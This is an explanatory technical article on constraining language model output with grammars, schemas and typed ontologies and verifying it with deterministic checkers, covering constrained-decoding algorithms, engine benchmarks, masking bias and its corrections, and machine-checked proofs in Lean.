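# Constraining language model output with grammars and typed ontologies, and verifying it with deterministic checkers

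## What is the difference between constraining a model's output and checking it?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, which does not guarantee that the text will be well formed, let alone true. A person can overlook a missing bracket, but such errors matter when the text goes straight into another program, such as a compiler or a database that expects a record with certain fields. Engineers therefore add deterministic programs, which always return the same result for the same input. A constraint acts while the model writes and blocks any continuation that would break a rule. A checker reads the finished text and accepts or rejects it.

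### Why sampling carries no guarantee

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step a model can produce any of tens of thousands of them, as Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), in *PICARD*, point out. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The software around the model then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole output $y_1 \dots y_n$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

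$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The usual formula for turning a model's internal scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero, so there is always some chance of a misplaced closing bracket. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the format, a 1,000-token record would come out intact only about 90% of the time. Always taking the likeliest token removes the randomness, but that token can still be wrong. Settings that discard unlikely tokens don't solve the problem in principle either, because they select tokens by probability rather than by the format's rules.

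Training can make a model much more likely to produce output in the required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports how often its models matched complicated record formats. An older GPT-4 model did so less than 40% of the time. A newer model that OpenAI had trained for the purpose reached 93%, and 100% when its output was also constrained. Better training can raise the 93%, but even a very high success rate is not a guarantee.

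A model's output could be in the correct format every time and still be false, because the model's probabilities measure how well a piece of text continues the text before it, not whether the text is true.

### Rules, specifications and checkers

A *grammar* is a finite set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. The grammar of JSON, a common text format for structured records, forbids a comma after the last entry in a list. A *schema* is narrower and describes one kind of record by its fields, the type of value each field takes, and sometimes the exact values allowed. A *type* is a class of things that determines which operations make sense on them; numbers, for example, can be added. A *typed ontology* applies types to things in the world. It is a formal vocabulary of entity types (such as pumps, patients, and court rulings), the relations that can hold between them, and rules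 about both.

A *checker* is a deterministic program that accepts a candidate, rejects it, or reports that it cannot decide. Compilers contain checkers for grammar and types. Proof assistants, which are languages for writing mathematics that a computer can follow, contain a *kernel*, a small program that checks every step of a proof. The language model is the *proposer*, which supplies candidates that nobody trusts until the checker accepts them. A second language model that judges the first one's work is not a checker in this sense. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls the step-by-step test in the proof assistant Lean far more stringent than asking another model whether an argument looks convincing.

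A checker tests output against a *specification*, a formal statement that people wrote down and that can differ from what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives the example of a statement that for natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, with $n$ at least 3, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, which might alert the person who wrote it, but Lean can't report that the word "positive" is missing because the intended theorem was never written down.

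Two properties describe how well a checker matches its specification. A checker is *sound* if everything it lets through satisfies the specification. It is *complete* if it lets through everything that does. The two come apart easily:

- Sound but not complete: suppose the specification is that a running program never adds a number to a piece of text. A strict type checker rejects every program that contains such an addition, including harmless ones in which the offending line sits in a branch that never runs.
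- Complete but not sound: suppose the specification is that a program sorts any list correctly, and the checker tries it on ten lists. Every correct program passes. So does a program that has merely stored the ten answers.

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no program that always finishes can decide every case of a nontrivial question about what other programs compute. For rich specifications, a designer therefore has to choose between rejecting some good candidates, accepting some bad ones, and allowing "cannot decide" as an answer.

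Constraints involve the same trade-off. *PRISM* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that force output into a JSON schema as "over-constrained" when they block unusual but valid records, and "under-constrained" when they admit ill-formed ones. The first fault makes a tool incomplete, and the second makes it unsound.

### Two designs

In *constrained decoding*, before each token is chosen, a program finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) does this with an incremental parser, which takes the partial text and the grammar and returns the allowed next tokens. The method needs the model's probabilities at every step. At the time, companies that sold access to their models over the internet mostly did not share these probabilities, so outsiders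 could use the method only on models they ran on their own machines.

The alternative is to let the model finish writing without constraints, then run a checker on the output. The checker can be any program, and it needs no access to the model's internals. If the checker rejects the output, the system can return it to the model for another attempt, often with an error message.

A sound constraint guarantees that any output the model finishes has a valid form on the first attempt. A sound checker guarantees only that it will accept no invalid output, so if every attempt fails, the user gets nothing. But a checker can test the complete output, while a constraint must be applied to partial output. A rule such as "the last figure equals the sum of the others" is easy to test on a finished table and awkward to enforce while the model is still generating it.

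Each design also misses a different kind of error. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), concludes that constraints during generation control "form but not content", so a database query can be grammatical and still request the wrong data. The survey also finds that, with external checkers, failures come mainly from differences between the task as people describe it and the formal version that the model produces.

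A system can both constrain a model's output and check it. PRISM, which Ma and colleagues built for automotive software and questions of legal jurisdiction, enforces structural rules during decoding and then uses validators to check rules about meaning. Some validators test a graph of entities and relations against stated conditions, and others are solvers that determine whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

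### A factory with two pumps and a tank

A small factory's ontology has two types, Pump and Tank, and one relation, *supplies*, which runs from a Pump to a Tank. Its inventory lists two pumps, P1 and P2, and one tank, T1. In the real plant, P1 feeds T1, and P2 is a spare with no pipe attached. An engineer asks a model to read the maintenance notes and record what supplies what. A schema requires each record to have a subject, the relation "supplies", and an object, where the subject and object are each the letter P or T followed by one digit. The model returns five candidate records.

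| Candidate | What is wrong | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| `{"subject": "P1", "relation": "supp` | The record breaks off | A grammar, applied to the finished text |
| T1 supplies P1 | A tank stands where a pump belongs, and the reverse | The type rule for "supplies" |
| P9 supplies T1 | The plant has no P9 | A lookup in the inventory |
| P2 supplies T1 | Well typed, but false | Evidence about the plant |
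| P1 supplies T1 | Nothing | |

A constraint alone doesn't exclude the broken record. Every token in it was legal, and the text could still have grown into a valid record, but the model hit a length limit first. OpenAI lists this among the exceptions to its guarantee. So does Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for a similar feature, which advises developers to look for the marker for a cut-off response and try again with a higher limit. A parser run on the final text catches the fault.

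Catching the next two faults takes different kinds of knowledge about the factory. "T1 supplies P1" breaks a general rule that would hold in any plant with the same ontology. The general rules allow a pump called P9, so the error in "P9 supplies T1" shows up only when it is checked against the list of what this plant contains. Ma and colleagues give a similar requirement from car software, that a record of one component calling an operation must refer to an operation that exists.

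The schema allows 20 names on each side, which gives 400 possible claims. The inventory cuts these to nine, because only three of the names belong to real items. The type rule cuts the nine to two, "P1 supplies T1" and "P2 supplies T1". Both have the right shape, the right types and real items, so the formal rules cannot distinguish them. To do that, somebody has to trace the pipe, read a flow meter, or consult a drawing that someone else made by tracing the pipe.

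More rules would not change this. If the ontology also required every tank to have exactly one supplier, a checker could report that the two claims conflict, but not which one to drop. If the checker could instead query a database of pipe connections, it would reject the false claim, but only because the database supplied evidence, and its verdicts would be only as good as the database. The original checker is sound and complete for its own specification, "a well-typed claim about known items", but the engineer wants true claims, and by that standard it is complete but unsound.

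Enforcing a rule during generation can also hide problems that a later check would reveal. In a plant this small, the engineer could write the inventory into the grammar, so that the model could produce only P1 or P2 as a subject. Suppose the notes mention a P9 because someone installed a new pump and forgot to register it. The grammar would force the model to write P1 or P2 instead, and the resulting record would be well typed but possibly false. A check run after generation would reject "P9 supplies T1", and a person might look into it.

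### From compilers to machine-checked theorems

Programs that check formal text are much older than language models. IBM released its first Fortran compiler in 1957, and compilers have rejected ill-formed programs ever since. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, an early language for machine-checked mathematics, in 1967. Leonardo de Moura started Lean, a later language of this kind, at Microsoft Research in 2013, its users began the shared library Mathlib in 2017, and a rewritten Lean 4 followed in 2021, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026).

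Also in 2021, Scholak and colleagues worked on turning plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Their models often wrote invalid code, so their method, PICARD, parsed each query as the model wrote it and rejected tokens that would make it invalid. With PICARD, models that had passable scores achieved the best results at the time on two standard tests. Cai and colleagues trace the later tools, starting with Synchromesh (2022), which added rules about types and about which names are in scope. The Outlines library followed in 2023 and XGrammar in 2025. XGrammar's developers reported a speedup of more than tenfold over existing engines.

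Commercial interfaces were slower to constrain output. In 2023 OpenAI offered a "JSON mode" that made valid JSON more likely but did not enforce a particular schema. On August 6, 2024 it introduced Structured Outputs, which enforced the schema, and credited Outlines and several other open-source libraries as inspiration. Anthropic released its version as a public beta on November 14, 2025 and made it generally available on February 4, 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

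Checkers were used on a much larger scale in 2026. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's model Claude had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He said in a statement that he had found it "working with Claude" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The written argument was more than 250,000 pages long, too many for anyone to read soon, but Alpöge also supplied 17 million lines of Lean.

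The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their members had compiled the code, used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and run the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. On December 2, Anthropic released another of Claude's results, a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes a rebuild from scratch, in which the Lean version passed three independent kernels.

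## How does constrained decoding keep output inside a grammar?

A constrained decoder blocks bad tokens as the model writes, so it needs a test for whether unfinished text can still become valid.

### One step of the algorithm

Call the set of all strings that a grammar allows its *language*, $L$. The *prefix language*, $L^p$, contains every string that some ending could turn into a member of $L$:

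$$L^p = \{\, s \mid \text{there is an } s' \text{ such that } s s' \in L \,\}$$

The ending may be empty, so finished strings belong to $L^p$ too. In the factory example, `{"subject": "P` is in the prefix language although it is not yet a record, but `{"subject": 7` is not, because the schema requires text there and no ending can make the string valid.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, use the name *completion engine* for the program that tests whether a string is in $L^p$. With $s$ as the text so far, each step of generation runs as follows:

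1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The completion engine tests, for each token $v$, whether $s$ followed by $v$ is in $L^p$.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every token that fails to zero. This is *masking*.
4. The end token, which marks the output as finished, survives only if $s$ is already in $L$.
5. The decoder divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and draws a token.

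If $A(s)$ is the set of tokens that survive and $x$ is the prompt, the new distribution is

$$q(v \mid x, s) = \frac{p(v \mid x, s)}{\sum_{w \in A(s)} p(w \mid x, s)} \quad \text{for } v \in A(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, describe the same thing as software implements it. The decoder adds minus infinity to the raw score of each disallowed token, so softmax, the function that converts scores to probabilities, gives that token a probability of exactly zero. The allowed tokens keep their relative odds at that step, but the probabilities of whole outputs can change.

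A decoder can avoid testing the whole vocabulary by drawing a token and testing only that one. In the version that Mündler and colleagues describe, if the token fails, the decoder sets its probability to zero and draws again without rerunning the model. The resulting distribution is the same as if the decoder had tested every token, and a few draws are usually enough.

The guarantee follows by induction. The text starts as the empty string, which is in $L^p$ as long as the grammar allows any string. Each token the decoder appends keeps the text in $L^p$. The end token is available only when the text is in $L$, so any output that stops with the end token is in $L$. The decoder also can't get stuck, because a string in $L^p$ is either complete or has at least one valid next character, and model vocabularies contain all the common single characters.

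An ordinary parser or type checker tests whether a string is in $L$, whereas a completion engine has to test whether it can be extended to a string in $L$. A standard JSON parser rejects both `{"subject": "P` and `{"subject": }` because neither is complete JSON, but the first could become valid with more text and the second could not. Some parsing algorithms can be adapted because they read from left to right and can report whether the text so far has a valid ending. Type checkers are harder to adapt. Mündler and colleagues give the example of a TypeScript program that breaks off at `parseInt(num`. A type checker reports an error because `parseInt` needs text and `num` is a number. But the model might be about to write `.toString()`, which converts the number to text and makes the program correct.

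### The factory record, token by token

If the fields always come in the same order with the same spacing, a single regular expression describes every record that the factory's schema allows:

```
\{"subject": "[PT][0-9]", "relation": "supplies", "object": "[PT][0-9]"\}
```

Here `[PT]` means P or T, and `[0-9]` means any digit. A standard procedure converts a regular expression into a *finite automaton*, a fixed set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the characters that lead from one state to the next. A string is valid if its characters lead from the start state to an accepting state. The automaton for this expression is a row of 58 states, one for each number of characters read, from 0 to 57.

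The table shows four moments as a model writes one of them. The probabilities are invented, and the table leaves out tokens that hardly matter.

| Text so far | State | The model's probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | `Here` 0.70, `{"` 0.20, `{` 0.05 | `{"` 0.80, `{` 0.20 |
| `{"subject": "` | 13 | `Pump` 0.50, `P` 0.24, `P1` 0.12, `T` 0.04 | `P` 0.60, `P1` 0.30, `T` 0.10 |
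| `{"subject": "P` | 14 | `1",` 0.60, `1` 0.20, `12` 0.15 | `1",` 0.75, `1` 0.25 |
| the whole record | 57 | end token 0.60, newline 0.30 | end token 1.00 |

At the start, the model would most likely have opened with a sentence such as "Here is the record", which the mask rules out. At state 13 its most likely token is `Pump`, which fails because the character after `P` must be a digit. The last row shows that the constraint is slightly stricter than the schema, because JSON allows a newline after a record and this expression doesn't.

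Models learned their tokens from the statistics of ordinary text, so token boundaries and grammar symbols often don't line up. For example, the token `1",` contains the end of a name, a closing quotation mark and a comma, which are separate symbols in a grammar. According to *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026), a token can match one symbol, several symbols, the beginning of a symbol, or a stretch that crosses from one symbol into another. A completion engine therefore has to run each token through the grammar character by character and remember any symbol that the previous token left unfinished.

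### Nested records need a stack

A finite automaton's only memory is its current state, which is enough for flat records, even when a field has no fixed length. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows a small automaton for records of the form `{"x": <integer>}`. It handles integers of any length with a single state that loops back to itself on each further digit.

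Nesting is a different matter. If records can contain lists, and lists can contain records, the decoder has to know which brackets are open and in what order, and an automaton needs a separate state for every combination. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, show that with $g$ kinds of bracket and nesting at most $d$ levels deep, the smallest automaton has

$$1 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{d} g^{\ell}$$

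states. JSON has two kinds of bracket, which makes 32 states for four levels and more than two million for twenty. With no limit on depth, no finite number of states is enough.

Engines for nested formats use a *pushdown automaton*, a finite automaton with a stack. In Alpay and Senturk's construction, each grammar rule becomes a small automaton. When one rule refers to another, the machine puts a return address on the stack and moves to the start of the second rule. When that rule is finished, the machine takes the top address off the stack and resumes there. Twenty levels of nesting need twenty addresses on the stack during generation, but no extra states.

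Converting a schema into rules of this kind is mostly mechanical. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) turns an object with fixed fields into a chain of rules, a list into a rule that refers to itself, and a choice between several shapes into a set of alternatives.

Some tokens are hard to judge in advance because their validity depends on the stack. Many vocabularies contain a token made of two closing braces, `}}`. Cao and colleagues point out that the first brace closes the inner object, while the second is valid only if the outer object already has all its required fields. So `}}` can be valid in one record but not in another, even at the same place in the grammar.

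A stack doesn't solve the problem of field order. The order of fields in JSON carries no meaning, so a schema with three required fields allows six orders. Cao and colleagues prove that an automaton that accepts $k$ required fields in any order needs at least $2^k$ states, because it must distinguish every set of fields already written. Twenty fields would take more than a million states. They also prove that a grammar for the same records grows exponentially. Engineers often allow only one order, as the factory expression does, which blocks valid records. Cao and colleagues instead keep a list of the fields written so far, outside the grammar.

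### How engines make masks fast

Some vocabularies hold more than 100,000 tokens. Checking each one against the grammar at every step would slow generation badly, so engines differ mainly in when they do this checking.

Outlines works out the allowed tokens in advance. According to *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), it compiles a schema into a finite automaton, stores a list of the tokens allowed in each state, and tracks the current state during generation. It then produces each mask by looking up the list for that state. The factory record would need at most 58 lists.

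XGrammar handles nested grammars, in which a token's validity can depend on the stack. According to Cao and colleagues, it precomputes which tokens are valid at each grammar position regardless of the stack, and tests only the rest, such as `}}`, during generation. It stores each mask using one bit per token.

llguidance, the engine inside the Guidance library, prepares almost nothing. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Once `Pu` has failed, `Pump`, `Pumps` and `Put` drop out together.

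*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed several engines on a collection of 9,558 schemas, most from real software projects. Across five groups of schemas, Outlines took a median of 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile a schema, and Guidance took 0.01 seconds or less. The model took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30 to 47 with Outlines, and only 6 to 10 with Guidance. XGrammar ran only in a separate comparison with different software, where it compiled schemas in 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and took about 65 milliseconds per token, against 36 to 44 for Guidance. The engines have changed since these tests, so the ranking may have too.

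A constraint can speed up generation because a grammar often leaves only one possible continuation. In a 57-character factory record, 53 characters are fixed, and the model generates only two letters and two digits. Guidance appends fixed text directly instead of running the model to generate each token. Engines can also avoid much of the remaining delay by computing the mask on the CPU while the model runs on the GPU.

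### Equivalent grammars, different costs

Different grammars can describe the same set of strings. Alpay and Senturk prove that such grammars always produce identical masks. A mask allows a token exactly when the text so far plus that token is a prefix of some string in the set, so the mask depends only on the set.

Two grammars that allow the same letters at every step can still require very different amounts of computation. For example, one grammar for strings of the letters a and b defines a string as either empty or a letter followed by a string. Another defines a nonempty string as either a single letter or two nonempty strings joined together. The mask never excludes a letter under either grammar, because every sequence of a's and b's is allowed. With the first grammar, the work per letter stays constant. The second gives 4,862 ways to parse a string of ten letters, because the joins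 can fall in so many places. An engine that keeps a compact record of all the parses has to add $t(t-1)/2$ entries when the $t$-th letter arrives, which comes to about 167 million entries in total after 1,000 letters.

This penalty applies to engines that preserve every parse. An engine that only computes masks can in principle discard most of that information. Redundant rules can also carry a smaller penalty. Alpay and Senturk compare two equivalent grammars for strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Their construction produces 8 states for the grammar with two rules and 15 for the one with a redundant layer.

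### Running out of tokens

The inductive argument covers only outputs that stop with the end token, so a record cut off by a length limit can still be invalid, like the broken one in the factory example. Dang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model writing JSON opens one brace after another until it reaches the limit. Raising the limit doesn't fix the output if the model keeps opening braces.

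Dang and colleagues fix this with a completion engine that masks a token unless a valid ending can follow it within the remaining token budget. To compute the mask, they work backward through the automaton, marking the accepting states, then the states one token away from those, and so on up to the full budget. With ten tokens left, the decoder allows only tokens that lead to states from which at most nine more tokens can complete the record.

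That method needs a finite automaton. For nested grammars, Collura and colleagues estimate the smallest number of tokens needed to complete the text from each combination of grammar position and stack, up to a maximum stack depth. Their decoder discards any token whose estimate exceeds the remaining token budget. The estimates can be too high but never too low, so every token the decoder keeps leaves enough room to complete the text, but it may also discard some tokens that would have worked. They prove that the decoder always returns a valid output if the estimate for the empty text fits the budget.

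Collura and colleagues list Guidance, Outlines and XGrammar among the engines that ignore the remaining budget. Dang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, OpenAI's interface ignores it too. But budget-aware masking can cut free text short. If the factory record had a free-text notes field, the mask could force the closing quotation mark in the middle of a sentence. The record would still parse, and a program downstream might not notice that part of the note was missing.

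### Schema features that engines don't support

An engine can enforce only the constraints it has translated correctly. JSON Schema has many features, and no engine that Geng and colleagues tested in early 2025 handled all of them. For each schema, they recorded whether the engine accepted it and whether the one output they then generated was valid. The table shows results for 1,240 hard schemas from GitHub, most with 100 to 500 fields.

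| Engine | Accepted the schema | Produced valid output |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% |
| No constraint | – | 13% |

The open-source engines all ran with the same small model, but OpenAI's engine ran with an OpenAI model, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. A schema also counts as a failure if compiling it or generating an answer took longer than 40 seconds, and these delays account for much of Outlines' low score.

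The gap between the two columns reflects the developers' choice between rejecting schemas they can't fully enforce and accepting them anyway. OpenAI rejected nearly all of these schemas and delivered valid output for the ones it accepted. XGrammar accepted the most but often failed to enforce everything in them. Geng and colleagues saw the same pattern across the 45 feature categories of the official JSON Schema test suite. XGrammar failed to compile test schemas in only 3 categories but let invalid records through in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and let invalid records through in one. A user would notice a rejected schema immediately, but would discover an unenforced rule only if somebody validated the output.

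Coverage was still incomplete in October 2026. Cao and colleagues' own compiler accepted 81% to 83% of the schemas they took from the same benchmark. They also tested a recent version of XGrammar on 305 schemas that their compiler had rejected, and it accepted 298. For 124 of these, a limited search found at least one invalid record that XGrammar's grammar would allow, and the true number could be higher. This proportion doesn't measure XGrammar's overall error rate, because they had picked schemas with two difficult features. One of the features, `oneOf`, requires a value to match exactly one of several descriptions. One schema in the audit listed "integer" and "number" among its options, and XGrammar accepted the value 0, which breaks the rule because it matches both.

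*ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from long documents. Each accepted only part of JSON Schema, and a 369-field schema for companies' financial filings produced no valid output. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that the strictness of enforcement also varies between vendors and versions, so a schema needs retesting when either changes.

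OpenAI and Anthropic both let a reply depart from the schema when the model declines a request on safety grounds. The response carries a refusal marker, which the receiving program should check for before reading any fields. Without this exception, a strict schema would force the model to fill in the fields instead of declining.

### Models that don't write from left to right

The algorithm so far assumes that each token follows a finished prefix, but *diffusion language models* start with a row of blanks and fill in several each round, in any order.

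Checking each position separately doesn't work when a diffusion language model fills several positions at once. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid, so a point is acceptable in either position, but a model that fills both at once can produce `..`, which is not a number. Their method combines the model's probabilities for all positions with the paths through a finite automaton, and samples a whole sequence from the valid ones. On a test of writing software function calls, it raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took its most likely option, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. It increased running time by less than 5%.

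Most parsers also can't read past blanks in the middle of the text. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model writing C code that has produced `for (`, one blank, and then `)`. A `for` statement needs two semicolons between the parentheses, but a blank normally holds only one token. An earlier method accepted the closing parenthesis because it assumed a blank could hold any number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues instead fill the blanks with samples from the model's predictions, run an ordinary parser on the results, and accept a new token if at least one sample can still lead to a valid program. In a trial on partial programs known to be completable, the method with ten samples recognized 98.1% of them for one model and 97.3% for another. It will therefore occasionally reject a good token, but it won't accept one that makes the program impossible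 to finish.

Fixing the order of fields especially harms diffusion models, because they may generate a later field before an earlier one. Cao and colleagues tested two diffusion models on 2,495 function-calling tasks, and every output was valid whether or not the order was fixed. Allowing any order raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6% for one model and from 37.3% to 81.6% for the other.

### Choosing among typed options in one pass

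Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, returns typed answers instead of writing text. A developer sends it data and a list of questions with fixed answer types. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types. A Choice picks from a list of options, a Score rates the data on a scale, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Jev answers every question in a single pass, in 70 to 500 milliseconds. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), says in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev never makes type errors and "can't hallucinate".

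The first claim is plausible, since there is no text to be malformed. The second depends on what counts as a hallucination. Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, objects that Jev can still call the sky red if red is on the list. He also argues that ordinary models can do much the same thing if a developer supplies the answer up to the point where the choice begins, then has the model generate a single token under a mask that allows only the listed options. Jev may still do better because its makers trained it for such decisions. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) reports a customer's test in which Jev shortlisted job candidates about as well as a small Google model, at 88% lower cost.

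Jev also answers each question separately. In the factory example, a developer could ask it to choose a subject and an object from P1, P2 and T1. Each answer would name a real item, but Jev could still choose P1 both times and record that a pump supplies itself, which is the `..` problem again. To prevent this, the developer could add a check in ordinary code, or ask one question whose options are complete claims, such as "P1 supplies T1" and "P2 supplies T1".

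## Does constraining the output make the answers worse?

A mask guarantees the form of an output, but it can also make some valid outputs much more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. A model that has to work through a problem inside JSON may also do worse than one that writes freely, even without a mask. Many experiments on structured output measure both effects together, which partly explains why their results conflict.

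### How masking distorts the odds

Suppose the factory's engineer adds an installation date to each record, and the grammar requires the year-month-day format, as in 2026-12-05. The maintenance notes give the date as 12/05/2026, and the model tends to copy that style. It starts with the token `12` with probability 0.9 and with `2026` with probability 0.1 (the numbers are invented). After `2026`, it always completes the date correctly. After `12`, it has a 99% chance of writing a slash, which the grammar forbids, and a 1% chance of continuing with digits and producing a valid but wrong date, such as 1205-12-26.

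With no mask, the chance of a valid date is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. If the engineer threw away the invalid dates, about 8% of the rest (0.009/0.109) would start with `12`, and the other 92% would be correct.

A mask gives a very different result. A year can begin with `12`, so that token is in the prefix language and the mask allows it. The model still picks it 90% of the time. At the next step the mask removes the slash and the model has to continue with digits, so 90% of the finished records give the pump a year in the 1200s.

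The engineer's filtered dates follow the *target distribution*, which is the model's own distribution conditioned on the output being valid:

$$p(y \mid x, L) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y' \mid x)} \quad \text{for } y \in L, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This keeps the model's relative preferences among complete valid outputs. Masking keeps its preferences among allowed tokens at each step, which is not the same thing. To sample from the target one token at a time, a decoder would need to know $h(s)$, the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from the text $s$, ends with a valid output. Alpay and Senturk prove that the correct probability for the next token $v$ is

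$$p(v \mid x, s, L) = p(v \mid x, s)\,\frac{h(sv)}{h(s)}$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.01 after `12`, 1 after `2026`, and 0.109 at the start, so `12` should have probability 0.9 × 0.01/0.109, or 8%. A mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to write one.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the model has no preferences. The grammar allows 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. A model that picks each digit at random should produce each string 1/17 of the time. Under a mask it produces 00000 half the time, because it picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the mask then forces the other four digits to be 0.

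This distortion isn't always harmful. If 00000 were the right answer, masking would produce it more often than sampling from the target distribution would. The effect is also small when the model rarely breaks the format. A masked model behaves like an unmasked one until the unmasked one would choose a forbidden token, so if 99% of unmasked outputs are valid, the mask can affect at most the remaining 1%.

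### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is *rejection sampling*, which lets the model write without a mask, discards any invalid output, and tries again. The valid outputs follow the target distribution exactly. The average number of draws is one divided by the probability of a valid output, so the date takes about nine draws, and a format that the model gets right once in a million attempts would take a million.

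*Grammar-aligned decoding* aims for the same distribution with less waste. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with an algorithm called ASAp, which estimates $h$ from failed draws. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls $h$ "expected future grammaticality" and describes how the estimates start too high and fall as the algorithm finds invalid prefixes. In the date example, suppose the first draw begins `12/`. ASAp subtracts that prefix's probability, 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, from the 0.9 it had assigned to `12`. That leaves 0.009 for `12` against 0.1 for `2026`, so the next draw already has the right odds.

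One failure is enough here because every invalid date is invalid for the same reason. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can remove it. When the errors are many and varied, ASAp is hardly faster than rejection sampling. Özgü and colleagues ran ASAp on a full grammar for database queries, and a single sample took about 84 minutes.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* works on many partial outputs at once. Dang and colleagues describe a version by Loula and colleagues (2025) that uses masking to propose each new token, then corrects for it. With 100 copies of the date, the steps are:

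1. Each copy draws a first token. On average 90 copies start with `12` and 10 with `2026`.
2. Each copy draws a second token under the mask.
3. The algorithm weights each copy by the share of probability that the mask left standing at that step. This is 0.01 for copies that started with `12` and 1 for the others.
4. It draws 100 new copies from the old ones in proportion to their weights. The totals are 0.9 and 10, so about 8 of the new copies start with `12` and 92 with `2026`.

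The result approaches the target distribution as the number of copies grows. With only ten copies, there is a 35% chance that none starts with `2026`, and reweighting can't bring back an option that no copy contains. Dang and colleagues therefore improve the proposals by training a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. They combine it with the grammar's automaton to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. Their method needed far fewer copies to approach the target.

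Özgü and colleagues estimate $h$ with less computation. They generate 1,000 outputs from the model without a mask, record which ones are valid, and fit a small classifier that predicts validity from the parser's current state and the candidate token. During generation, the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by the classifier's prediction. On 14 small grammars for logical formulas, the simpler of their two main classifiers came closer to the target than plain masking on 12, and took no longer. ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples per grammar, took more than five times as long as masking and was further from the target on 11. These tests measured closeness to the model's own probabilities, not whether the formulas were correct.

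*GrammarRL* (2026) instead changes the model, training it with the mask on and rewarding good complete outputs so that its choices at each step suit the constraint.

### Why exact conditioning is hard

All of the faster methods approximate $h$ because computing the probability of a valid output exactly is #P-hard in general, as Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting how many solutions something has, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. Researchers don't expect any efficient algorithm to exist for such problems.

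The proof turns a counting problem into a question about a language model. It starts with a logical formula that has $m$ true-or-false variables and builds a model that writes $m$ random bits, one for each variable, and then tests the formula on them. If the formula is true, the model stops. If not, it writes one more symbol and then stops. The constraint is that the output must have exactly $m + 1$ tokens, counting the end token. The probability of a valid output is then the number of solutions divided by $2^m$, so computing it would also count the solutions.

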